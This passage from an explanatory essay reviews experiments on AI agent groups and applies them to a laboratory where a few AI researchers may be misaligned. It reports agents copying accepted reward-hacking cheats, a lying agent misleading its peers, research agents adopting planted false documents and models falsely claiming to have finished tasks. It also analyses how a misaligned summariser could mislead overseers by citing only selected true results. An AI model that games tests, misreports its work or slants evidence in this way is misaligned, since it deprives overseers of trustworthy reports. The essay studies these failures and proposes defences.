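Here m is A's lead in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The model's own leaning towards A is h, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time. If everyone else supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time. A group that starts unanimous for B will therefore settle at about 94% support for B and stay there for a very long time, even though every member leans towards A. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. It can happen when β is above 1 and the leaning, h, is weak enough (below about 0.27 when β is 2). More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma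 3 27B, an open Google model, compared with about 60% for the version of Gemini they tested and 30% for ChatGPT.

Their equations also give the number of stubborn agents needed to reverse a group's position. The table applies these equations to 50 ordinary agents that currently support A, again with β = 2.

| How often an agent would choose A in an evenly divided group | Stubborn supporters of B needed to turn the group |
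|---|---|
| 69% | About 20 |
| 50% | About 10 |
| 31% | About 2 |

The equations predicted the tipping points in the experiments well. They also predicted that a group could keep its new position after the stubborn agents left. In one run, 35 stubborn agents changed the position of 50 others on how to classify gender, and the change lasted. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original position even after being exposed to 225 stubborn agents.

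This study uses "misaligned" in an unusual sense, to describe a group that holds a different opinion from the one it would have reached from an even start. Some of the pairs of opinions were harmless, such as tea against coffee. The agents saw no arguments or evidence and had no record of their own earlier answers, so the list of other agents' opinions was almost all they had to go on. The commercial models were small, fast versions with reasoning turned down or off. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because they found that more capable models followed the majority more closely.

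### How many peers it takes

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a single agent that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it accepted the claim too. One or two endorsements usually made little difference, but over a narrow range of higher counts the agent went from almost certainly refusing the claim to almost certainly accepting it.

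That range depended on who the peers were and on the agent's instructions. For a plausible forecast, three expert peers were enough to make acceptance more likely than not, while it took between nine and ten peers whom the prompt described as unreliable. Agents that the prompt described as credulous gave in to a single peer, and those described as sceptical never gave in.

The agents responded sensibly to experts, but perhaps not to unreliable peers. They gave each unreliable peer's endorsement less weight but still added the endorsements up, even though ten endorsements are no better evidence than one if "unreliable" means no better than guessing.

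Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another. For a borderline claim, 67% of agents ended up accepting it when their neighbours were also one another's neighbours, compared with 43% when the same number of links were placed at random, because an agent that needs several endorsements is more likely to get them from a tight cluster. In the network models, by contrast, one good study can change a scientist's mind wherever it comes from. Once a group of agents had agreed, it stayed in agreement after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had started it. However, the models were very small, with three and seven billion parameters, and the agents were judging a forecast for the next day, which nobody could yet check.

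### Whether a captured group recovers

The groups did recover in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026). The study used 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, as security analysts who had to pass an alert to a human or dismiss it. Agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. After 15 honest rounds, the researchers replaced two to six agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

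Honest agents influenced one another a good deal even without an adversary. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing, and a single agent dismissed the first 39% of the time and the second 34%. In groups of 12 honest agents, the gap reversed and grew to 28 percentage points, with the second alert dismissed more often. Someone who had tested only single agents would not have expected this.

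The honest agents dismissed the borderline alert about 61% of the time with two adversaries, 66% with four and 68% with five. Magistrali and Shani had forecast each figure to within a percentage point, using only how the agents responded to one another before the attack. With six adversaries, some groups reached what they call capture, in which at least three-quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. When the researchers removed or replaced the adversaries, the average dismissal rate returned to roughly its original level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30. Individual groups were less steady, and all four that lost their adversaries without getting replacements later crossed the capture threshold again.

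Both this result and De Marzo and colleagues' follow from how strongly agents react to one another, although the two seem to conflict. If a 10-point rise in the share of a group that dismisses the alert makes each agent 15 points more likely to dismiss it, the change grows, and the group can stay in its new position without help. If each agent becomes only 9 points more likely, the change fades. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, β is the largest value that the ratio of the agents' change to the group's change can take, and a group can get stuck only if β is above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the ratio for their agents was at most about 0.9, although their margin of error included values above 1.

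Researchers could therefore estimate in advance whether a group of agents would recover, by watching how its members respond to one another in ordinary work. But so far Magistrali and Shani have made forecasts for only one model and one kind of task.

### One liar among five witnesses

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents evidence and a question with a right answer. In each of 120 stories, people move an object several times, such as a turnip that goes from a pantry to a box, to a bottle, and back to the pantry. Each agent sees only some of the moves, but together the five have seen enough to work out where the object is. They share what they saw, discuss it for three rounds, and vote. Each group consisted of five copies of one model: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Grok 4.5.

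Every story was run twice, once with honest agents and once with one important witness lying about its ending. That witness's vote didn't count, and a majority meant that at least three of the other four agreed. Honest groups found the object in 261 of 360 runs, and groups with a liar found it in 51 of 360. In the other 309 runs with a liar, about half the groups agreed on the liar's location and about half reached no agreement. Grok 4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when someone lied.

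In every story, a second, honest witness had also seen the final move, so the group had access to the truth. But by the last round, 71% of the three remaining agents' statements supported the liar's account and 25% supported the honest witness's.

The agents may not have been reasoning badly. The most damaging lie was a report of an extra move after the real last one. An honest witness can say where she last saw the turnip, but she can't rule out that somebody moved it later, so if everyone is telling the truth, the later report should be believed. The agents were much like the reader of the 26 low studies, who reasons correctly and doesn't suspect the source, except that the agents' record contained something false. They also worked together on only one problem, so they could not learn whom to trust as Holman and Bruner's doctors did.

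The lie did nearly all its damage when it was first told. In further runs with GPT-5.5, the important witness said nothing, and the others still found the object in 93 of 120 stories. When the witness told its lie once and left before the discussion, they found it in only 37, about as few as when it stayed to argue. Honest agents repeated the false account to one another, then repeated what they had heard from each other. By the third round, agents relying only on the false account were on average 2.7 steps away from the original statement, compared with 1.3 for those relying only on the true one. Repetition made one statement look like several, as when a policymaker counts the same study twice.

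### Agents that write research reports

The experiment closest to ordinary research used programs that search the web, take notes and write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put false documents among the sources available to such programs on 100 research tasks. They tested two open systems, each with three language models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the documents' false conclusion as its own.

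No report reached the false conclusion without a false document, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the share never rose above 61%. Unlike the agents in the opinion experiments, which seemed to simply count sources, these agents responded more to what a source looked like. When the document resembled a scientific paper, 61% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 37.5% when it resembled a social media post. A prestigious institution's name also helped, though less. Timing mattered most. The rate was 40.5% if the document arrived before the research began and 85.5% if it arrived just before the system wrote its report, too late for other evidence to displace it.

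Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also adopted false conclusions, but it was more influenced by the prestige of their source. It endorsed 54% of the false conclusions attributed to prestigious institutions and 8% of those attributed to obscure ones.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five different models, with access to a search engine, all judged to be false. Three of those models also powered systems that later adopted the false conclusions. The models could therefore recognize the falsehoods, but the systems did not reliably use that ability while collecting material for a report.

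### Cheating in a research swarm

In the studies so far, the researchers introduced the bad influence. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described a case in which it arose on its own. According to tbreak, they asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could use a message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful submission.

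One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Its trick appeared in the library, and fake proofs of the remaining open problems followed within 27 minutes. The agents' instructions had forbidden cheating and warned that the system would detect it. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating by checking the fake proofs, refusing to continue or filing complaints (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). Nobody was monitoring the complaints channel (Import AI, 2026).

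This was a single run without a comparison group, so it can't show whether the library caused the cheating to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test, or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

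In the main model tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To isolate the effect of acceptance, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. Acceptance made copying much more likely, but 68% of agents copied the cheat even when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that they can't pass honestly.

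Vaid also put one cheater into networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not last there. Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how models compare may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

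These agents copied a forbidden method, which is different from coming to believe something false. The effect on a research community can be similar, because a fake proof in a shared library looks like a result that others can build on.

### Peers and data

In the network models, a scientist's belief depends on data, not on how many colleagues agree with her. In several of the experiments with language models, the number of peers mattered most, and De Marzo and colleagues' formula contains only that number and the model's own leaning.

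Counting peers can be reasonable if they reached their views independently. Suppose seven of an agent's ten peers accept a claim and three reject it, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If all ten judged for themselves, the chance that the claim is true is about 84%. But if six of the seven copied the other one, the agent sees the same count even though only four peers judged for themselves. Three of those four rejected the claim, so the chance that it is true is about 31%.

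Groups of AI agents are especially likely to have this problem because their members are often copies of one model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong too. Narrow attention adds to the problem. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed groups whose members average one another's estimates but attend mainly to the most prominent sources. When attention is narrow enough, the group's combined estimate is no more accurate than the average of eight independent ones, however many agents join. Its typical error would then be at best about a third of a single agent's, compared with a tenth for 100 independent agents.

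Most of these experiments gave the agents little evidence, so they do not establish that language models favor the majority view over evidence. Ashery and colleagues' question had no right answer, De Marzo and colleagues supplied only opinions, and Magistrali and Shani told their agents that they would gain 100 points for matching a partner and lose 50 for differing. When Magistrali and Shani added an explicit rule against dismissing an alert with missing records, the honest agents mostly followed it, even with six adversaries in a group of 12. Arguments from the adversaries made them slightly less likely to do so.

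None of the experiments let agents settle a question by collecting new data. Independent data saved the simulated climate scientists and corrected the doctors each time they switched to the company's drug. The agents are more like the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model, who learn everything from others. A group of AI agents that could run its own tests might resist a committed minority better than these groups did, but it might do worse if its members accepted one another's reports without repeating the tests.

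The adversaries were also simpler than a real one would be. They followed a script in sessions of at most about 100 rounds, and most repeated one position or told one lie. A misaligned agent in a real laboratory could choose when to be honest, and could build a good record first. None of these studies tested an adversary that shares only genuine results, or one that directs resources to colleagues whose methods suit its goals, although the network models suggest that these strategies are effective and the hardest to detect.

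### What the defences achieved

The simplest defence is to add members who have no stake in the question. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When they joined the discussion, the number of groups that agreed on the liar's false location fell by 90%, but the number that found the object did not rise. The observers replaced false agreement with doubt, which is an improvement if a wrong decision would be worse than none. This does not help against an adversary who, like the tobacco companies, only wants to prevent agreement.

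Making honest agents' reasons visible had mixed results. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, three adversaries who argued their case raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, and not at all when they were visible. But on another alert, honest agents who could see one another's reasons dismissed it more often even without adversaries. Under attack, they reached capture an average of 39 rounds sooner than agents who saw random words of the same length. Visible reasoning made the group less responsive to the adversaries, but the group also started out closer to the threshold.

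Warnings worked better, especially early ones. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. In the networks of 256, warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still copied it after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record may be safer, though Vaid didn't test that.

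Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of their report-writing systems, which adopted between 60% and 76% of the false conclusions when it had no defence. An instruction to verify important claims reduced this to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. A second agent that checked the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two models but was worse than either alone for the third. The checking agent searched the same sources as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

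The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different developer's family. It also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate. That finding is more optimistic than most of the results here, perhaps because the teams chose different models and tasks.

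Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much of a group's attention any one source can take. In their analysis this removes herding, but they designed the limit for groups of honest agents who copy the most prominent members. It would reduce a prominent liar's influence to the same level as everyone else's. That may still be too much, since one agent in five was enough to mislead Yan and colleagues' groups.

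Another approach is to record where each piece of evidence came from. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) simulated a mining settlement in which a tribunal had to decide whether sabotage had caused a collapse. When each warning sign carried a record of the reading it had replaced, the tribunal blamed the wrong party in four of 107 cases instead of 44. The settlers followed fixed rules and were not language models, so the test shows only that such records can help a group that always consults them. The agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment could see who had said what, and most still backed the liar.

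## What this implies for AI researchers when a few are misaligned

Most of the agents in those experiments could only read what the others had written. AI systems that do research for a laboratory can also run tests, and some writers expect them to correct their own and each other's mistakes.

### The hopeful argument

Corrigible AI systems support their own correction by the people responsible for them. In *Corrigibility*, a blog post he labelled "rambling", Paul Christiano (2017) claims that such systems don't have to share their overseers' values exactly. He reasons that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent wants its successors to have the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better,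 so small flaws should shrink with each generation. He writes that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

Christiano applies the same reasoning to compound agents, which consist of many AI systems working together. Their values may drift as they become more capable, but they will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy their corrigibility. This reasoning extends easily to a laboratory of roughly corrigible AI researchers who find and repair one another's faults.

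*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a more practical reason for hope. Much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, consists of software experiments. AI agents can run these at computer speed, often with less computing power than it takes to research more capable systems. Carlsmith thinks people judge this kind of experimental work fairly well, as they do in physics or biology. Doing a lot of it could improve the methods for checking the more philosophical parts, which people judge badly. He concludes that "we have a real shot", though most of his essay is about how automating alignment research could fail.

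Christiano acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that corrigibility learned through training may fail in circumstances unlike the training, and corrigibility can't protect against its own failure. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the basin is just an abstract way of describing engineers who test a design, find problems and fix them. If so, the pull towards good outcomes is only as strong as the engineers' ability to find problems.

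There is also very little data. Max Harms, who proposes training AI systems only to be corrigible, said in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested his proposal. The hopeful argument rests on reasoning about what such systems would want, and so far it has no experimental support of its own.

### How much research AI agents already do

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own use of AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

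In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second program reviews activity afterwards and picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of these.

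These are a company's measurements of itself, but they still show that people at one leading laboratory can't be reading most of what its AI researchers do and must rely on programs to choose which parts they read.

### Wanting to correct a mistake and being able to find it

Christiano's argument is mainly about motives, but good motives didn't keep the cardiologists or the simulated policymakers from being misled. The cardiologists' studies measured only heartbeats, and the policymakers heard a slanted selection of the truth.

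A community of corrigible AI researchers could fail in the same way. Suppose 97 of 100 agents want to help their overseers correct mistakes, and the other three want the overseers to believe something false. The 97 will fix any faults they notice, but if the three share only genuine results that support the false belief, each report may contain no fault to notice. The 97 would also defer to their overseers, who may have read the same slanted selection of results.

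The hopeful argument therefore works best for unintended errors, which a colleague is likely to expose by redoing the work. Carlsmith makes the related point that human science's record of judging research "hasn't had to be robust to lots of active sabotage". Similarly, a manager's usual checks may catch a programmer's innocent bugs but miss the ones he has hidden on purpose.

### How each tactic would look in AI research

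An agent that summarises other agents' work is in the best position for selective sharing. Laboratories will need such agents, since nobody can follow thousands of researchers. A misaligned one could cite only the results that suited it, and cite them all accurately. No experiment has tested an AI agent that does this. The liar among Yan and colleagues' witnesses told falsehoods, and the documents in Zhu and colleagues' study contained them, so the concern about accurate but selective citation rests on the simulations and the tobacco pamphlet.

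Biased production would mean running many small tests and reporting only the convenient ones. In the earlier example, a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. Ten honest reports of 100 trials each contain, on average, 100 more successes than failures. An agent that runs tests of ten trials and releases only those with more failures than successes needs about 1,260 trials to cancel that surplus, roughly 13 times what one honest colleague runs. With single-trial tests, it needs only about 220. A human scientist would struggle to do 13 times a colleague's work, but an agent might manage it with enough computing power if nobody counted its abandoned runs.

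AI agents already misreport their own work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. This differs from industry-funded doubt because the agents were probably trying to pass a test, not to persuade others of a conclusion.

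An agent could hide a moderate bias among chance variation, as the drug company did in Holman and Bruner's model. By the same square root rule, it could shift the success rate in reports of 1,000 trials by about three percentage points without standing out. We can only guess whether a misaligned AI system would show that much restraint. Carlsmith expects deliberate sabotage to be harder to catch than ordinary cheating, because a saboteur can behave well whenever it suspects a test.

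The remaining danger doesn't require a misaligned agent. A laboratory that copies whichever methods look most productive can spread a bad one, much as in Holman and Bruner's simulation of industrial selection. It can do so faster than in the simulation, where newcomers learned the popular method one at a time, because it can give all its agents the same new instructions in an afternoon.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why the selected methods may be bad. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Where people can't reliably tell good research from bad, this training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. The problem gets worse if agents also design the measures of success. Agents already optimize for scores that humans invented, such as one for how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor.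 If an agent invents a flawed score, every later project that optimizes for it inherits the flaw.

This danger also has the most evidence from AI agents. Vaid's agents and agents at Google DeepMind both copied cheats that the system had accepted.

### One slanted summary among 100 researchers

The formula from the simulations of selective sharing shows how much one summariser could mislead someone who also reads original reports. Suppose 100 honest AI researchers each test a new safety technique. It works 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one, but the person in charge knows only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. She reads ten of the reports, chosen fairly. She also reads a misaligned agent's summary, which cites every report in which the technique worked less than half the time and no others.

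The table counts evidence as successes minus failures, so a positive balance moves her towards the truth.

| | Ten trials per researcher | 100 trials per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the ten reports she reads | +10 | +100 |
| Reports the summary can cite | About 26 | About 13 |
| Evidence from the summary | −79 | −82 |
| Balance | −69 | +18 |
| Balance if she ignores repeated reports | −61 | +26 |

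With ten trials per researcher, she becomes almost certain that the technique is worse than the old one. She would have to read about 80 of the 100 reports herself to avoid this conclusion, or 45 if she recognised the repeats. With 100 trials per researcher, she needs nine reports, so ten are just enough.

The margin is thin, and the figures are averages. Results vary a good deal by chance from one set of experiments to the next. With 100 trials per researcher, she would still favour the wrong answer about a third of the time after a single round. It would take about 17 rounds, each with fresh experiments and a slanted summary, to bring that below 5%. Without the summary, her ten reports would mislead her less than once in a thousand rounds.

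The result doesn't depend on the number of misaligned agents. One is enough, because it uses the results of the 100 honest researchers. As in the simulations, a bigger field can make matters worse. If she still reads ten reports of 100 trials, she starts to drift toward the wrong conclusion once there are more than about 120 researchers.

Fewer, larger tests would again help. If ten researchers ran 100 trials each instead of 100 researchers running ten each, she could read every report, and her balance would be about +92 instead of −69.

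The example is a calculation about an imaginary reader who takes every report at face value and never asks how many the summary left out. A real overseer might be more suspicious, but she might also read none of the reports and rely only on the summary.

### Copies, records and speed

AI researchers differ from human ones in ways that change the models' assumptions, sometimes for the better.

Most importantly, AI agents are often copies of one model. Suppose any particular agent has a 3% chance of being misaligned. If the agents went wrong independently, a group of 100 would contain about three misaligned members. It would have at least one 95% of the time and almost never more than ten, so most of the group would be honest. If misalignment comes entirely from the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that all its copies share), there is a 97% chance that none of the 100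 is misaligned and a 3% chance that all of them are. The simulations of a biased minority don't apply then, because there is no minority. If all the agents are misaligned, the group has no honest member to notice the sabotage, much as when one industry paid for nearly all the research on lead.

Real groups probably fall somewhere between. All 100 agents at Google DeepMind ran on the same model, yet some cheated while about a quarter opposed the cheating, presumably because they had seen different things. A malicious document could also corrupt a few agents without affecting the other copies. So a minority of copies can be misaligned, but a laboratory can't assume that its misaligned agents are a minority.

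Copies may also share blind spots when they review one another. Human reviewers in the peer review trial mentioned at the start missed about 71% of major errors. If five reviewers missed errors independently at that rate, all five would miss about 18% of them. Five copies that always catch the same errors would miss 71%, as many as one reviewer. Human reviewers share some blind spots too, so the real gap between humans and copies would be smaller.

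Shared assumptions can do the same to a body of research in which every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI researchers, each with evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten rely on one theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming would then be about 9%, and another hundred papers built on the same theory would hardly lower it.

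An AI laboratory also has a much better record of its research than historians have of the tobacco industry's. It owns the machines, so it can log every test an agent starts, including any the agent abandons as inconvenient. By contrast, when the Sugar Research Foundation stopped paying for Project 259, the unfinished work disappeared for decades.

Anthropic's monitors are meant to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Leaving a true result out of a summary doesn't look like a threat, and an automated reviewer could easily miss it, so someone still has to check the log.

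Reproducing published results has become much easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later AI systems had reached the top of the scale. Such checks would expose invented figures and perhaps honest mistakes. They wouldn't help the reader of the slanted summary, because all 26 reports would reproduce perfectly. She needs new trials or the 74 reports she hasn't seen.

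Speed helps both honest and misaligned agents. Honest agents can run a decisive experiment in days, while the cardiologists had to wait years for deaths to accumulate, and a laboratory that finds a fault in an agent can retrain or replace every copy at once. But agents can produce reports faster than people can check them. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues expect people under such pressure to miss more mistakes.

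Finally, for some questions, independent evidence never arrives in time. The simulated climate scientists recovered because new temperature data kept arriving regardless of what anyone believed. Research on making AI more capable has a similar check, since a method that doesn't work produces a disappointing model and the laboratory tries again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research lacks a safe version of this check. To test conclusively whether a powerful system will misbehave when it has the chance, researchers would have to give it the chance. Trial and error spared patients in later decades from the heartbeat drugs, but with a powerful AI system the correction would come too late.

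### Defences and their costs

Larger tests that researchers register in advance would protect against both slanted summaries and convenient small experiments. In human science, registration depends on researchers remembering to do it and editors insisting on it. A laboratory could have its software register each test automatically, before the agent sees any result. But with the same computing power, running ten times as many trials per question would mean studying a tenth as many questions. Exploratory work, where nobody yet knows what to measure, would suffer most. Large tests of the wrong thing would still mislead, as a larger trial that measured heartbeats would have done.

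Complete reporting takes less work and helps a good deal. The reader of the slanted summary, like the policymaker who knew how many studies existed, can learn from how few reports it contains. If she knows that it cites every low result among 100 reports of ten trials each, a count of only 26 favours the truth by roughly 250,000 to one. An agent could get around this by citing only a few of the low results, so she would need the full list of outcomes, not just the number of reports.

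Agents can also learn to cheat from a complete record. Some of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. A laboratory may therefore want to keep a full record for its auditors and give its agents a copy with the cheats removed, but it would have to trust someone to remove them.

If a person reads reports at random, the summariser no longer chooses her evidence. If three of the 100 researchers are misaligned and she reads ten reports, there is about a 27% chance that she reads any of theirs, and on average they supply only 3% of what she reads. Their influence is limited to their share of the population, whereas the summariser's was limited only by the number of other people's results it could use. Ten random reports of ten trials each would still point the wrong way about 13% of the time by chance. She would also read a lot of dull work and probably miss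 the best paper of the month.

Bowkis and colleagues note that the obvious alternative, having an agent choose the few most important papers, only moves the trust to the agent's judgement. They suggest instead that agents write a few new papers that capture the findings of a whole body of research. The laboratory would score these papers by how well a separate agent, reading nothing else, could predict the conclusions of the original research. This should expose a slanted summary, since an agent that had read only the 26 low reports would expect a success rate of about 35% in the rest and be badly wrong. Nobody seems to have tried this method, and it depends on the original reports being honest and on the separate agent not sharing the summariser's aims.

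A laboratory could also weight each agent's reports by how often fresh trials confirm them. Holman and Bruner's doctors did something similar and mostly learned to ignore a company with a large bias. Smaller biases take more trials to detect. By the square root rule, an even chance of detecting a bias takes about 1,100 trials if the bias is three percentage points and 10,000 if it is one point. That many trials would be impractical for most drugs but could be feasible for software. The replications should be unannounced, because an agent that could tell which reports would be checked could be honest in those and slant the others.

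An agent could still build a good record and then use it to mislead others once, on the question it cared about. Reputation would also predict a copy's behavior less well than a person's, since a model update may change how every copy behaves while the name stays the same.

The last defence is to stop allocating resources by productivity alone. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that rewarded productivity made the community less reliable when a company was already paying some researchers. For AI researchers, the equivalent of a grant is computing power. A laboratory could allocate part of it by lottery, or reserve some for methods that the rest of the laboratory has abandoned. Much of that computing power would go to poor ideas. Laboratories racing one another have little reason to accept this, especially for safety work. In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work received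 about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

None of these measures would help much if every agent were misaligned, including the ones that keep the register and run the replications. To guard against that, a laboratory needs people or systems that don't share the same training. It could use another developer's models as reviewers, although it may not want to show its research to a rival's system, and models from different companies learn from much the same text. It could also bring in outside people. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access to its systems and data as its own staff, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

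Outside readers have already found faults that insiders had missed or accepted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's objections included the sample size and the wording of the questions. People produced the survey, and there was no suggestion of sabotage, so this case supports outside review in general but isn't evidence that it works against a misaligned agent.

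### Testing the analogy

True but selected results can mislead a careful reader. This is a mathematical result, and it holds for anyone who reasons as the simulated policymakers do. In experiments, language-model agents have given way to confident liars and copied accepted cheats, although mostly in short sessions with scripted adversaries. De Marzo and colleagues also reached different results from Magistrali and Shani on how long the damage lasts.

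Comparing a misaligned AI researcher to a tobacco company assumes that the AI has a steady aim, the patience to pursue it through other agents' honest work, and enough understanding of its readers to know what they will overlook. In 2025, Carlsmith doubted that models of the time were scheming, and thought the first models able to do top-level alignment research might not be either. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and still expect misleading results, from errors that agents share and reviewers can't see. The industrial histories are probably a better guide to that possibility than to sabotage. Hegsted and the cardiologists were not trying to deceive anyone, and the problem was how others selected, paid for and copied their work.

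Experimenters could test much of this now. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training ended, so that the experimenters know the right answers and the agents don't. The same design would suit tests of selective sharing. The first team's agent could summarise a hundred genuine reports without making any false statements. The experimenters could then measure how often overseers who read the summary reached the wrong conclusion, with and without each defence.
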